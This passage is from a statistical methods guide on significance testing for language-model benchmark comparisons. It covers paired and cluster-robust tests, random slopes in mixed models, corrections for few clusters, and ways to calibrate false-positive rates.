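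A common way to calculate an interval is to resample the items and keep the judge fixed. Anand found that this made intervals 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow for a single judge, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 13% to 48%. Anand also compared two sets of answers from the same system, found a false-positive rate of only 2.5%, and concluded that the problem is a lack of power. But a judge that favours a system favours both sets of its answers equally, so the system-by-judge interaction cancels in this comparison. The 2.5% is therefore not evidence about the false-positive rate for two different systems that are equally good on average across judges but not according to the one judge used.

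The size of the interaction depends on which judges an analyst considers. Anand's panel of nine included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. Reliability is the share of variance in the systems' measured scores that reflects real differences between them. With one judge and unlimited MT-Bench items, it was at most 0.60 for the full panel and 0.80 for the six current judges. If a claim concerns only how one named judge rates two systems, that judge is fixed, the interaction is part of the true gap, and more items reduce the remaining error.

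Changing the judge's task can help more than adding judges. When Anand asked four judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for scores, the interaction nearly vanished, and the maximum reliability with one judge rose to 0.986. Only 11 systems had complete data, but the lower end of the 95% interval, 0.934, was still above every MT-Bench figure for scores.

In pairwise judging, the order of the answers is another shared factor. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so showing every system's answer first against a common baseline would not cancel it. As with a judge's preferences, adding items would only make the estimate of the biased result more precise. Judging every pair in both orders balances the advantage within each comparison.

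## Choosing the analysis

The choice of analysis follows from the claim and the design, and an analyst can make most of it before seeing any scores:

1. List the factors that the claim generalises over, such as items, passages, training seeds, prompts or judges. Treat all other factors as fixed.
2. Average each model's decoding runs on each item.
3. If both models answered the same items, subtract one model's average from the other's on every item.
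4. Check what the differences still have in common. Differences that share a passage, judge or training seed are correlated if the claim generalises over that factor.
5. Count the levels of each random factor. With fewer than about 20, the usual formulas give noticeably too many false positives and need a correction.

| What the claim generalises over | Analysis |
|---|---|
| Decoding only (these models on these items) | Standard error from the spread of runs within each item |
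| Items | Paired test on one average difference per item |
| Passages, templates or other clusters of items | Cluster-robust standard error or cluster bootstrap on those differences |
| Training seeds, on these items | t-test on one mean score per trained model |
| Items and also seeds, prompts or judges | Two-way standard error, or a mixed model with crossed random effects |

Mixed and Bayesian models can analyze every row, but they're mainly useful when data are missing or several factors are random. Averaging balanced data has little downside. *Analysis of multiple-period group randomized trials* (Moyer, Heagerty and Murray, 2022) simulated medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. In its test runs, analyzing group averages gave the same p-values as analyzing every individual and was much faster.

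### One difference per item

Let d_i be model A's average score on item i minus model B's. The gap is the mean of the N differences, and its standard error is

SE = s_d / √N

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. The test compares gap/SE with a t-distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. It needs no assumption about how strongly runs or models are correlated, because the spread of the d_i already reflects both. It does assume that items are independent, so it fails when items share a passage or when the claim also covers new judges or training seeds.

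For a claim about exactly these items, the standard error comes from the variance of each model's m runs on each item, s²_Ai and s²_Bi, with m at least 2:

SE² = (1/N²) × Σ_i (s²_Ai + s²_Bi)/m

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library with three paired tests. One randomly flips the signs of the item differences, or tries every combination of signs if there are 12 items or fewer. Another resamples the differences after shifting their mean to zero. The third is McNemar's test, which needs a single right-or-wrong score per item. All three treat items as independent. The library resamples whole clusters only in a separate function for confidence intervals, so running the comparison function on a reading benchmark gives a test that ignores which questions share a passage.

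Chandrahas used the library to compare nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. The test could not pair the models' answers because only overall accuracies were public. Chandrahas argues that a paired test could only reduce the number of non-significant gaps. That would be true if the questions were independent, but MMLU's questions are grouped by subject. Pairing halves the variance by Wang's rule of thumb, and the grouping nearly doubles it again if Kotawala's median design effect on the related MMLU-Pro applies. For a claim about new subjects, the two adjustments could therefore roughly cancel.

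### Cluster-robust standard errors

If items share passages, the analyst can apply the shorter form of Miller's formula to the differences. With G clusters, and T_c for the total of the deviations from the mean difference in cluster c,

SE² = [G/(G − 1)] × (1/N²) × Σ_c T_c²

The factor G/(G − 1) corrects for estimating the mean from the same clusters. The clusters must be independent and reasonably numerous. A few very large clusters can dominate the sum and make the estimate unreliable even when G is large.

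Crossed designs need a two-way version. Suppose J judges score both models on all N items. Let x_ij be the difference between the models on item i according to judge j, and e_ij its deviation from the overall mean. Then

SE² = (1/(NJ)²) × [Σ_i (Σ_j e_ij)² + Σ_j (Σ_i e_ij)² − Σ_i Σ_j e_ij²]

The first sum covers correlation within items and the second covers correlation within judges. Both include the square of every deviation, so the third sum removes one copy. The formula needs many items and many judges, and in small samples the result can be negative.

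Training seeds need a different formula because each seed belongs to one recipe. With s_A² and s_B² for the variances of the trained models' mean scores within each recipe, and d_i now averaged over seeds,

SE² = s_d²/N + s_A²/S_A + s_B²/S_B

where S_A and S_B are the numbers of seeds. This is slightly too cautious because leftover noise from individual scores enters both the item term and the seed terms. For a claim about these items only, the first term disappears, leaving the ordinary t-test on seed means.

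### Bootstraps that resample whole clusters

A cluster bootstrap uses repeated sampling instead of a variance formula. For a benchmark with G passages, each sample consists of G passages drawn with replacement, along with all their items, all runs of those items and both models' scores. The bootstrap calculates the gap between the models in each of several thousand samples, and the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those gaps.

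A cluster bootstrap relies on the same assumptions as the cluster-robust formula, but it also works for quantities without a convenient variance formula, such as F1 scores or a model's rank. Resampling single items or single runs destroys the correlation that the method is supposed to preserve.

Resampling the runs within each drawn item, as Zhou and colleagues did, counts some decoding noise twice, because the item averages already vary with that noise. This probably explains part of why their interval for GPT-4.1 was wider than the formula's (18.2 points versus 17.6). The double counting makes the interval only slightly too wide, so the error is conservative.

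With few clusters, bootstrap intervals are too narrow, as *DMAIC-Bench* and Bodner both found. Three training seeds are an extreme case. Drawing three seeds with replacement can produce only ten distinct combinations, and each draw has a one-in-nine chance of containing the same seed three times, which leaves no variation between seeds.

### Why a model comparison needs item slopes

A linear mixed model for two models' scores on shared items is

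score = μ + βx + b_i + g_i x + noise

where x is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. The gap in the whole population of items is β. The item's random intercept, b_i, makes it easy or hard for both models. The item's random slope, g_i, is the amount by which its own gap differs from β.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain why omitting the random intercept and omitting the random slope have different consequences. In their example, people read two kinds of words and respond 40 milliseconds faster on average to one kind. Some people are faster overall, but that affects both kinds of words equally and can't create a difference between them, so leaving out the intercept mostly reduces power. The size of the effect also varies between people, and for one person it is 134 milliseconds. A sample with several such people would show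 a difference between the words even if the average effect in the population were zero, so leaving out the slope raises the false-positive rate.

An analyst who includes only item intercepts in a benchmark comparison assumes that B leads A by the same amount on every item. Any real variation in the gap then looks like noise that more runs would average out. With V_gap for the variance of g_i and V_noise for the two models' combined decoding variance, as before, the true variance of a gap estimated from m runs per item and model is

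V_gap/N + V_noise/(Nm)

but in balanced data the model with only intercepts estimates it as

V_gap/[(2m − 1)N] + V_noise/(Nm)

The table converts the ratio of these variances into false-positive rates for two values of the ICC of differences.

| Runs per item and model | False-positive rate, ICC of differences 0.2 | False-positive rate, ICC of differences 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 14% |
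| 5 | 16% | 32% |
| 20 | 40% | 60% |

With one run per item, a slope cannot be distinguished from noise, and the model with only intercepts is equivalent to a paired t-test. With five runs, the intercept-only model does slightly worse than pooling the paired differences as if they were independent, which gives 14% and 26%. Even careful analysts can miss this problem, because a model with a random effect for every item appears to account for the repeated runs.

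In the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the statistics language R, the formulas for three common designs are

```
score ~ model  + (1 + model | item)
score ~ model  + (1 + model | item) + (1 + model | judge)
score ~ recipe + (1 + recipe | item) + (1 | seed)
```

In each bracket, the 1 stands for an intercept and the other term for a slope. Judges get a slope because each one scores both models, while training seeds get only an intercept. The formulas for judges and seeds assume one score per combination, so an analyst should average repeated runs first or add a term for each item-judge or item-seed combination. In balanced data, the first formula gives the same test as analyzing one average difference per item, unless the estimated slope variance is zero.

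### Crossed designs with several factors

More factors make the choice harder. Frossard and Renaud simulated psychology experiments in which 18 people responded to 18 or 36 stimuli, with 4,000 datasets per setting. Their main design had three factors: the group a person belonged to, the kind of stimulus, and an experimental condition that every person experienced with every stimulus. In a benchmark study, language models would correspond to the people and items to the stimuli.

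Random intercepts alone gave false-positive rates of 13.4% to 14.0% in a test of whether kinds of stimuli differ. The equivalent for benchmarks is testing whether language models in general do better on chemistry than on physics. An intercept for each language model doesn't account for some being relatively stronger at chemistry than others.

Results were far worse for the interaction between groups of people and the experimental condition, with rates of 70% to 82%. Someone who tests whether a new prompt helps larger language models more than smaller ones faces the same problem. Each model responds to the prompt in its own way, so the two size classes can differ by chance when each contains only a handful of models. Thousands of scores per model make this chance difference look certain.

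Including every possible slope and correlation kept the false-positive rates for both tests between 5.0% and 6.5%, but the software failed to fit this structure in 9% to 42% of the datasets. Frossard and Renaud's proposal, gANOVA, keeps all the slopes but omits the correlations between random effects and uses one variance for all levels of a factor, so it needs eight variance parameters instead of 90. It always converged in the reported settings, with false-positive rates of 5.0% to 5.9% for the same two tests. The choice of slopes is therefore critical, but an analyst can simplify the rest of the structure considerably.

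### Logistic and Bayesian models

For right-or-wrong scores, a logistic mixed model puts the same terms on the log-odds scale:

log[p/(1 − p)] = μ + βx + b_i + g_i x

The statistical model assumes that item effects follow a normal distribution on that scale. But an AI model always passes or always fails many benchmark items, which fits this assumption poorly and can make estimates unstable.

The logistic model also tests a different null hypothesis. Suppose A has a 90% chance of answering each of two items correctly, while B has a 99% chance on one and 45% on the other. Their average log-odds are the same, so β is zero, yet A's average accuracy is 90% and B's is 72%. An analyst making a claim about accuracy should convert the fitted model's predictions back to percentage points or use the item averages directly.

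A hierarchical Bayesian model has the same structure plus a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, including the standard deviations of the random effects. Software combines the priors with the data to draw thousands of plausible values for β, and the analyst computes an interval from them. Such a model can combine many sources of variation and accounts for uncertainty in the estimated variances. With few seeds or judges, however, the prior largely determines the estimated variance between them. A 95% Bayesian interval also doesn't guarantee a 5% false-positive rate, and Bowyer and colleagues tested theirs only on clustering that followed the model's own prior.

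*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of this kind to the scores of seven language models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. It included random effects for model and language, and for every pairing of model, benchmark and language. On language-understanding benchmarks, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance. On reasoning benchmarks, the largest share, 46.3%, came from the interaction between model and benchmark, meaning that different models did well on different benchmarks.

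That interaction lets the difference between models vary across benchmarks, just as the slope lets it vary across items. A claim that one model reasons better than another in general is based on a sample of only six reasoning benchmarks, however many questions they contain. Uppadhyay and colleagues recommend reporting reasoning results separately for each benchmark, which avoids the general claim.

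### Letting the data choose the structure

Analysts who are unsure about the structure often fit several and keep the one with the best score on an information criterion. The two most common are

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, k the number of parameters and n the number of observations. Lower values are better. BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily once n exceeds seven.

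*Performance of the Kenward–Roger Method when the Covariance Structure is Selected* (2007) tested the use of AIC and BIC to choose a covariance structure, on data simulated from 15 structures. When the analyst used the true structure, tests with the Kenward-Roger adjustment often had adequate false-positive rates, depending on the sample size and the structure's complexity. When AIC or BIC chose the structure, the rates were always above the target, though BIC came closer than AIC. Neither criterion chose the true structure often. An earlier account of this work, Gomez's *Performance of the Kenward-Project when the Covariance Structure is Selected* (2004), suggests that the samples may have been too small to distinguish so many structures.

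Selection probably raises the false-positive rate because the same data are used to choose the covariance structure and to run the test. A structure can be selected because it fits a chance pattern, and the Kenward-Roger adjustment is then calculated as if the analyst had known that structure in advance.

Selecting models by AIC or BIC also worked badly in trials that assign whole groups to treatments. Murray and colleagues found that the models these criteria favoured often had inflated false-positive rates, and Moyer and colleagues later advised against relying on either criterion. Moyer and colleagues simulated trials with 10, 20 or 40 groups per treatment, 40 people per group and five measurement times. Omitting each group's own changes over time from the model severely inflated the false-positive rate unless the ICC was very low. Including that term when the data had no such variation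 made little difference to the rate. A benchmark analyst faces a similar choice with item slopes, where an unnecessary term usually does less harm than a missing one.

Frossard and Renaud tested another data-driven method, which starts from the most complex structure and removes random effects that the data don't seem to support. It worked well for differences between kinds of stimuli, but for the interaction of all three factors its false-positive rates were 19% to 50%, compared with 5% to 8% for gANOVA.

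Comparing structures is no help if every candidate lacks the important term. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, studied whether language models find it more acceptable to harm someone for the greater good after a group discussion. Six language models rated moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, either alone or in groups of two or three copies. The researchers compared three mixed models for ordered ratings:

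| Random effects | AIC |
|---|---|
| Intercept for each dilemma | 38,759 |
| Intercept for each dilemma, and a slope for repetition | 38,653 |
| Intercepts for each dilemma and each repetition | 38,761 |

They chose the second structure, which lets ratings of each dilemma drift over repeated presentations. But the question was whether groups differ from single models, and none of the three structures lets that difference vary between dilemmas. The formulas also have no term for the discussion, even though agents in the same discussion read the same arguments.

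The estimated effect of discussion was 0.31 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.046. The true standard error would have to be 3.4 times as large for the effect to lose significance. That implies a design effect of about 12, which is large, but Lamberti's code-review data reached 12.4. The effect also varied between dilemmas. It was clear in those that involve harming someone personally and absent in impersonal ones. All six language models showed the shift in personal dilemmas, though one did so only in groups of three. This supports the result across models, but they all rated the same dilemmas. Adding a slope for group discussion within each dilemma would show how far the result extends to new dilemmas.

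Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, found the same weakness in tests of interactions. Omitting only the slope that matches the tested effect can be as harmful as omitting every slope. Moyer and colleagues likewise found that an unstructured matrix for individuals did not make up for a poorly modelled group effect.

### Maximal or selected random effects

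Psychologists disagree about how many random effects to include. Barr and colleagues recommend the maximal structure, with every intercept, slope and correlation the design allows. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues reply in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) that this wastes power and that analysts should keep only the terms the data support.

Barr and colleagues compared mixed models of varying complexity with traditional tests in simulated experiments. *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models* lists their eight conditions, which differed in the number of items, in whether each item appeared under both treatments, and in whether the treatment had an effect. When people or items appeared under both treatments, models with only random intercepts could have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates. Maximal models did well on both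 false positives and power, even when they included random slopes that were absent from the simulated data. Selecting a structure from the data usually added almost no power.

They mainly argue that the design already shows which slopes could exist. Researchers plan experiments to detect average effects, so tests for slopes often have too little power, and analysts drop slopes that are real. There is also no agreed procedure for selecting slopes, so an analyst can try several procedures until the result looks good. Goldstein-Greenwood (2025), in *Keep it maximal*, quotes their conclusion that researchers worry too much about overfitting the data and too little about "underfitting the design".

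Matuschek and colleagues simulated 50 people who each responded to 20 items under two conditions, giving 2,000 observations per dataset. The noise in a single response had a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds. They tested for a difference between the conditions when the true difference was zero and when it was 25 milliseconds. In the case least favourable to the maximal model, the condition had the same effect on every person and item. The table shows results from 10,000 simulated datasets.

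| Random effects in the model | False-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal | 3.0% | 36.4% |
| All slopes, no correlations | 3.3% | 37.7% |
| No item slopes or correlations | 4.2% | 42.7% |
| No person slopes or correlations | 4.0% | 40.3% |
| Intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |

The maximal model detected a fifth fewer real effects than the model with only intercepts. Most of this loss arose because its test was stricter than the nominal 5% level. With a threshold adjusted to give 5% false positives, the maximal model would have about 44% power by a rough normal approximation, nearly the same as the intercept-only model. An analyst could set this threshold by simulation and keep the slopes.

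Matuschek and colleagues then let the slopes vary, with standard deviations from 0 to 120 milliseconds. They started from the maximal model and removed terms as long as a likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value above 0.2. When the slopes were small, up to about 40 milliseconds, the selected model had more power than the maximal model. Its false-positive rate was above 5% but not much higher than the maximal model's highest rate across the range. This comparison is lenient, because at a particular slope size the selected model could still have a clearly higher rate than the maximal one. They also discarded every dataset in which any of the models failed to converge, so the simulation leaves out convergence failures, which are common in practice.

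The dispute matters less for comparisons of two AI models than it does in psychology. The maximal structure for items has only an intercept, a slope and their correlation, and most benchmarks have hundreds of items from which to estimate them. Matuschek and colleagues limit their advice to typical experiments in their field and say that much larger samples could be different. With 100 items, the paired t-test has a threshold of 1.98 instead of 1.96. Allowing for item slopes therefore makes significance only slightly harder to reach, so there is little reason to drop them.

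The dispute does matter when an evaluation has many factors but only a few judges, prompts or language models. If the full model doesn't converge, Barr and colleagues suggest removing the correlations between random effects, or even the intercepts, before removing a slope for the tested effect. Matuschek and colleagues also mention choosing the structure on one dataset and testing the hypothesis on another. A benchmark team could use a pilot run or an earlier pair of models for this, and record the chosen structure before scoring the new models.

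### Few clusters or seeds

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the ICC, and recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses when there are few clusters. The table, which assumes equal-sized clusters with normally distributed averages, shows why. Its middle column is for a cluster-robust test that omits the factor G/(G − 1) and uses the usual threshold of 1.96.

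| Clusters | False-positive rate without corrections | Threshold with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 15% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 6% | 2.01 |

The simplest remedy is to include the factor and take the threshold from a t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the same assumptions, this restores the 5% rate exactly. If clusters differ greatly in size, a jackknife is safer. It recalculates the gap G times, leaving out one cluster each time:

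SE² = [(G − 1)/G] × Σ_c (gap without cluster c − gap)²

A cluster that strongly influences the result then adds a large term to the sum. Sign-flip tests on cluster totals are another option when there are six or more clusters, but they assume positive and negative deviations are equally likely.

In linear mixed models, the Kenward-Roger adjustment has the same purpose. In Moyer and colleagues' simulations, a simpler rule for the degrees of freedom gave too many false positives with an unstructured matrix and few groups. Kenward-Roger kept the false-positive rate near 5% when the model included the right group-level terms. The adjustment is meant for linear models, so an analyst with 0/1 scores would have to average them first.

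None of these corrections adds information. An analyst who can't add seeds or judges can narrow the claim instead, for example to the average verdict of the three judges used.

With a single trained model per recipe, the seed variance is unknown, but the analyst can calculate how much of it the result could withstand. Suppose one recipe leads by 3 points and the standard error from items is 1 point. Seed variation with standard deviation σ_s adds 2σ_s² to the variance, so the lead remains significant only if

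1.96 × √(1 + 2σ_s²) < 3

This requires σ_s to be below 0.8 points. The Nepali models had seed standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.97 points on their own measure, and the Greek reasoning models had 4.4. Unless similar models have shown much smaller variation, the analyst should claim only that one trained model beats the other.

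## Checking the false-positive rate of the chosen test

Every test makes assumptions about which scores are correlated. An analyst can check them by applying the test to data in which the two models have no true gap and counting how often it rejects. The practical ways to get such data are to simulate them, run one unchanged model against itself, or randomly swap the two models' labels.

Take an invented benchmark with 200 items in 40 clusters, such as 40 passages with five questions each. Models A and B answer every item five times, which gives 1,000 paired differences. The variance of one difference is 0.25, of which 0.01 comes from clusters, 0.04 from items within clusters and 0.20 from runs. Model A leads by four points, and the claim covers new clusters. The true variance of the gap is

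0.01/40 + 0.04/200 + 0.20/1,000 = 0.00065

so the correct standard error is 2.55 points.

| Analysis | Standard error (points) | p-value of the four-point gap | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 1,000 differences | 1.58 | 0.011 | 22% |
| Average the runs of each item | 2.12 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Average each cluster | 2.55 | 0.12 | 5% |

Pooling divides all three variances by 1,000, and averaging by item divides the cluster variance by 200 instead of 40. The rate in the last row is 5% only with the corrections for a small number of clusters. With a threshold of 1.96 and no G/(G − 1) factor, it would be 6%.

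With real data, nobody knows the true variances, so nobody can read the last column off a formula.

### Simulating data with no true gap

For the invented benchmark, a null simulation has four steps:

1. Estimate the variance components. The five differences for one item have an average variance of 0.20, which is the run component. Item averages within a cluster have a variance of 0.08. Subtracting the leftover run noise, 0.20/5, gives an item component of 0.04. Cluster averages have a variance of 0.026, and subtracting 0.08/5 gives a cluster component of 0.01.
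2. Set the true gap to zero. Draw one random shift for each cluster, one for each item and one for each run, with these variances, and add them up to get 1,000 artificial differences.
3. Apply the planned test exactly as it will run on the real data, including any rule for switching methods when a model doesn't converge.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count the share of rejections.

If the true false-positive rate is 5%, its estimate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 simulated datasets and 0.2 percentage points with 10,000.

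Uncertainty in the variance components is a bigger problem. With 40 clusters, the estimated cluster component of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.006. If the true value were 0.01, the estimate would be zero or negative about 4% of the time. An analyst should therefore repeat the simulation with other plausible values of the components.

| True cluster variance | Pooled test | Item averages | Cluster averages |
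|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 29% | 14% | 5% |

Only the test on cluster averages keeps its false-positive rate across the whole range.

A simulation can't reveal a correlation that the analyst left out of it. Suppose the analyst overlooks the passages and simulates only items and runs. The estimated item variance then includes the cluster variance and is about 0.05. The simulated items are all independent, so the test on item averages appears to have a false-positive rate of 5% when its real rate is 10%.

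Checking whether the simulated data resemble the real data may not expose such a mistake. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) simulated the answers of 24 language models to look for links between questions beyond those that ability and a preference for certain answer letters would produce. One candidate for the simulation was the Rasch model, in which questions differ only in difficulty. The paper tested its rule for judging whether a candidate was adequate on data from a richer model, in which questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak language models. The rule wrongly accepted the Rasch model every time. When the data did come from the Rasch model, the rule usually rejected it.

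Normal draws are also a simplification when scores are right or wrong. This hardly matters for an average over 200 items with moderate pass rates. For a small benchmark, or one whose items both models nearly always pass, the simulation should draw passes and failures instead.

### Comparing a model with itself

A same-model comparison checks the false-positive rate on real scores. The analyst runs one unchanged model twice through the whole evaluation, labels the two sets of results A and B, and applies the planned test, so the null hypothesis is true by construction. Estimating the rate takes many such comparisons. Even with 100 independent ones, the estimate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points if the true rate is 5%. An analyst with ten runs per item can split them into two groups of five in 126 ways, but these splits are not independent because they reuse the same answers.

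The check finds problems in how the scores were collected. Suppose the tester sends all of A's requests in one batch and all of B's in another, and each batch shifts the scores on all items by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. In the invented benchmark, the test would then reject in about 17% of same-model comparisons, provided each comparison uses fresh batches. A simulation built from the cluster, item and run variances would miss this, because a shift common to all items can't be distinguished from a gap between the models.

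However, a same-model comparison does not test for item-by-model variation. A model has the same pass probability as itself on every item, so the cluster and item components of the difference are zero. Only the run component remains, so the 1,000 differences are independent. If both models have similar decoding noise, all three analyses in the first table have a false-positive rate of about 5% in this check. Pooling therefore passes, even though it rejects 22% of the time when two different models are equally good on average but have different strengths. Anand's comparison of one system with itself missed judges' preferences for the same reason.

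Kübler and colleagues used this kind of check in their case study, comparing Llama 3.1 8B with four theoretically lossless variants: a plain rerun, a different inference engine, one graphics processor instead of eight, and older hardware. Small rounding errors changed 1.3% to 2.8% of the scores on 25,282 items. Three tests, which combined the six benchmarks in different ways, gave p-values between 0.56 and 0.99, so they flagged none of the variants. The same tests clearly flagged a copy that had lost 1.7 points with its weights compressed to four bits.

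The four passes are weak evidence about the false-positive rate. A test with a 22% false-positive rate would still pass four independent comparisons 37% of the time, and these four were not independent, because they shared a baseline. The tests could also detect only losses, and all four variants happened to score slightly higher than the original. The data include rounding noise and the correlation between two versions' scores on one item, but almost no item-by-model variation. The tests also assume that items are independent.

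Kübler and colleagues also checked repeated runs, using 24 runs of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on each question of two benchmarks. They averaged the runs of each question because pooling reruns can make any uneven split significant. The test did not flag a complete rerun that scored 0.47 points higher (p = 0.76), but it flagged a version limited to 32,000 tokens of context, which scored 7 points lower.

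Comparing two runs of the same model can't reveal an inflated false-positive rate if too few verdicts change for the test to reach significance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) retested two models on whether they reject flawed problems and accept valid ones, in eight groups of 18 to 20 items. McNemar's test gave p = 1 in every group, but the exact version of the test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six changed verdicts, and seven of the groups had three or fewer. In the remaining group, 7 of Claude Opus 5's verdicts on 18 flawed problems changed, but its total number of rejections only fell from 9 to 8.

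### Swapping the model labels

A permutation check keeps the real scores of both models and randomly swaps their labels. Swapping the labels of a pair of scores reverses the sign of their difference. The swap has to cover a whole independent unit, which in the invented benchmark is a passage:

1. Toss a coin for each of the 40 clusters. On heads, reverse the signs of all 25 differences in that cluster, from five items with five runs each.
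2. Calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this many times. If b of m shuffled gaps are at least as large as the observed one, ignoring sign, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

The swaps preserve every correlation within a cluster, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them. But the result depends on which data each coin toss swaps together.

| What one coin toss swaps | Standard deviation of the shuffled gaps (points) | p-value |
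|---|---|---|
| One run | 1.59 | 0.012 |
| One item with all its runs | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| One cluster with all its items | 2.60 | 0.12 |

A permutation test that swaps at the wrong level has the same error as the corresponding formula. The test that Kübler and colleagues offer for averaged runs decides at random, for each item, whether to swap. They say it controls false positives at any sample size, but this requires the items to be independent. In the invented benchmark, a two-sided version would have a false-positive rate of about 10%.

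An analyst can also use the shuffled data to check another test. The pooled test rejects about 23% of the time on data with randomly swapped clusters. This is slightly above its true false-positive rate of 22% because random signs exaggerate the variation between clusters, as in Bodner's data.

*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can configure software environments, swaps model labels for whole families of tasks at once. This suits its design because tasks in the same family share parts of their setup. Each swap reverses the sign of the score differences in that family. The 14 families give 16,384 combinations, few enough to try them all. Gemini 3.6 Flash beat Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with p = 0.0015, since only 24 combinations gave a gap at least as large. The gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 was not significant (p = 0.59).

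*Measured or Real?* (2026) used permutation to check a method for comparing many models. It shuffled each item's scores among the models, which makes all models equal, and repeated this 200 times on each of four benchmarks. The method found at least one false difference in 5.0% to 7.0% of the shuffles, consistent with a true rate of 5%. But shuffling each item separately removes any correlation between items, so on MMLU, whose questions are grouped by subject, the check cannot show whether clustering by subject affects the false-positive rate.

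A permutation test treats the units it swaps as independent. If it swaps passages, it ignores any correlation between passages that come from the same article or are marked by the same judge. Like other sign-flip tests, it can also have the wrong false-positive rate if the models are equal on average but A is much better on a few passages and B is slightly better on all the others. This can be a problem when there are few clusters, but it does little harm when there are many of similar size.

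### Larger calibration studies

Kotawala simulated right-or-wrong scores for two models on 500 items and tried five paired tests: four versions of McNemar's test and a bootstrap that resamples items. The five simulation settings covered accuracies from 50% to 90% and different correlations between the models, with 1,500 datasets per setting. Every test's false-positive rate was within 1.1 percentage points of 5%, and each estimate had a random error of about 0.6 percentage points.

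This is good evidence for paired tests on independent items. The simulation includes the correlation between two models on the same item but leaves out repeated runs and clusters. Kotawala handled subject clusters in a separate analysis. With one run per item, the clusters in the invented benchmark would raise the false-positive rate of such a test only to about 7%. Averaging five runs raises the rate to 10%, because averaging removes most of the run noise and makes the cluster variance, which the test ignores, a larger share of the total. A test that works well with single runs may therefore do worse with repeated runs.

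*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) covers smaller benchmarks and introduces a Python package called evalstats. Arawjo simulated right-or-wrong scores, continuous scores and ratings from 1 to 5, mostly with up to 100 items. The simulations also used real results from two collections of benchmarks, where Arawjo randomly swapped the two models' scores on each item to make the null hypothesis true.

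For continuous scores, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, had average false-positive rates between 4.6% and 4.9% on both simulated and real data. A bootstrap test had rates of 6.6% on simulated data and 6.1% on real data. For right-or-wrong scores, the version of McNemar's test that Arawjo recommends was conservative, with rates of 1.9% on simulated data and 3.2% on real data. Even the recommended tests had rates of 7% to 10% in some individual settings, but chance could explain much of that because each setting had only 300 datasets.

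For right-or-wrong scores, the ordinary bootstrap had a low false-positive rate but poor confidence intervals. Its nominal 95% interval for the gap between two models excluded zero in only 2.3% of simulations without a true gap, but it contained the true gap in only 78% of all simulations. One likely reason is that the interval has zero width when the two models agree on every item, so it contains the true gap only if that gap is zero.

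Arawjo also ran the package's main function on simulated data 717,600 times and found error rates close to their targets. But these simulations use one run per item, and Arawjo leaves validating the package's methods for repeated runs to future work. Swapping scores item by item also removes correlation between items, so the results do not cover passages or templates. None of Arawjo, Kotawala, or Kübler and colleagues tested a design with both repeated runs and clusters, like the invented benchmark.

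The check should cover the whole procedure, including every comparison that could be reported as a main result. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations, although each test had a target false-positive rate of 5%. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, lowered the overall rate to 4.2%. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of their three tests is significant, which can raise the false-positive rate to as much as 15%.

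None of the three checks can detect a biased judge. If a judge favors long answers, a model that writes at length gets a higher expected score even if its answers are no better. A test can then correctly find a difference in scores when there is no difference in quality. In Arawjo's example of 860 student essays on four topics, a panel of six language models found a clear difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained human raters had found none (p = 0.47). The panel had agreed well with human ratings on a sample of essays, by a standard measure of agreement. Arawjo corrects the test by having people mark a random sample, which is used to estimate both the judge's bias and the uncertainty in that estimate. Over 300 different samples of 30 essays per topic, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time.

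### What to report

A reader can judge a significance test only if the report describes the design as well as the p-value. For the invented benchmark, five entries are enough:

| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The difference between these two trained models' expected scores on new passages of the same kind |
| Independent units | Passages |
| Counts at each level | 40 passages, 200 items, five runs per model and item |
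| Variance components of the paired difference | 0.01 for passages, 0.04 for items, 0.20 for runs |
| Standard-error method | Cluster-robust with the factor G/(G − 1), compared with a t-distribution with 39 degrees of freedom |

The result would then be a gap of 4.0 points, with a standard error of 2.55, a 95% interval from −1.2 to 9.2 and p = 0.12.

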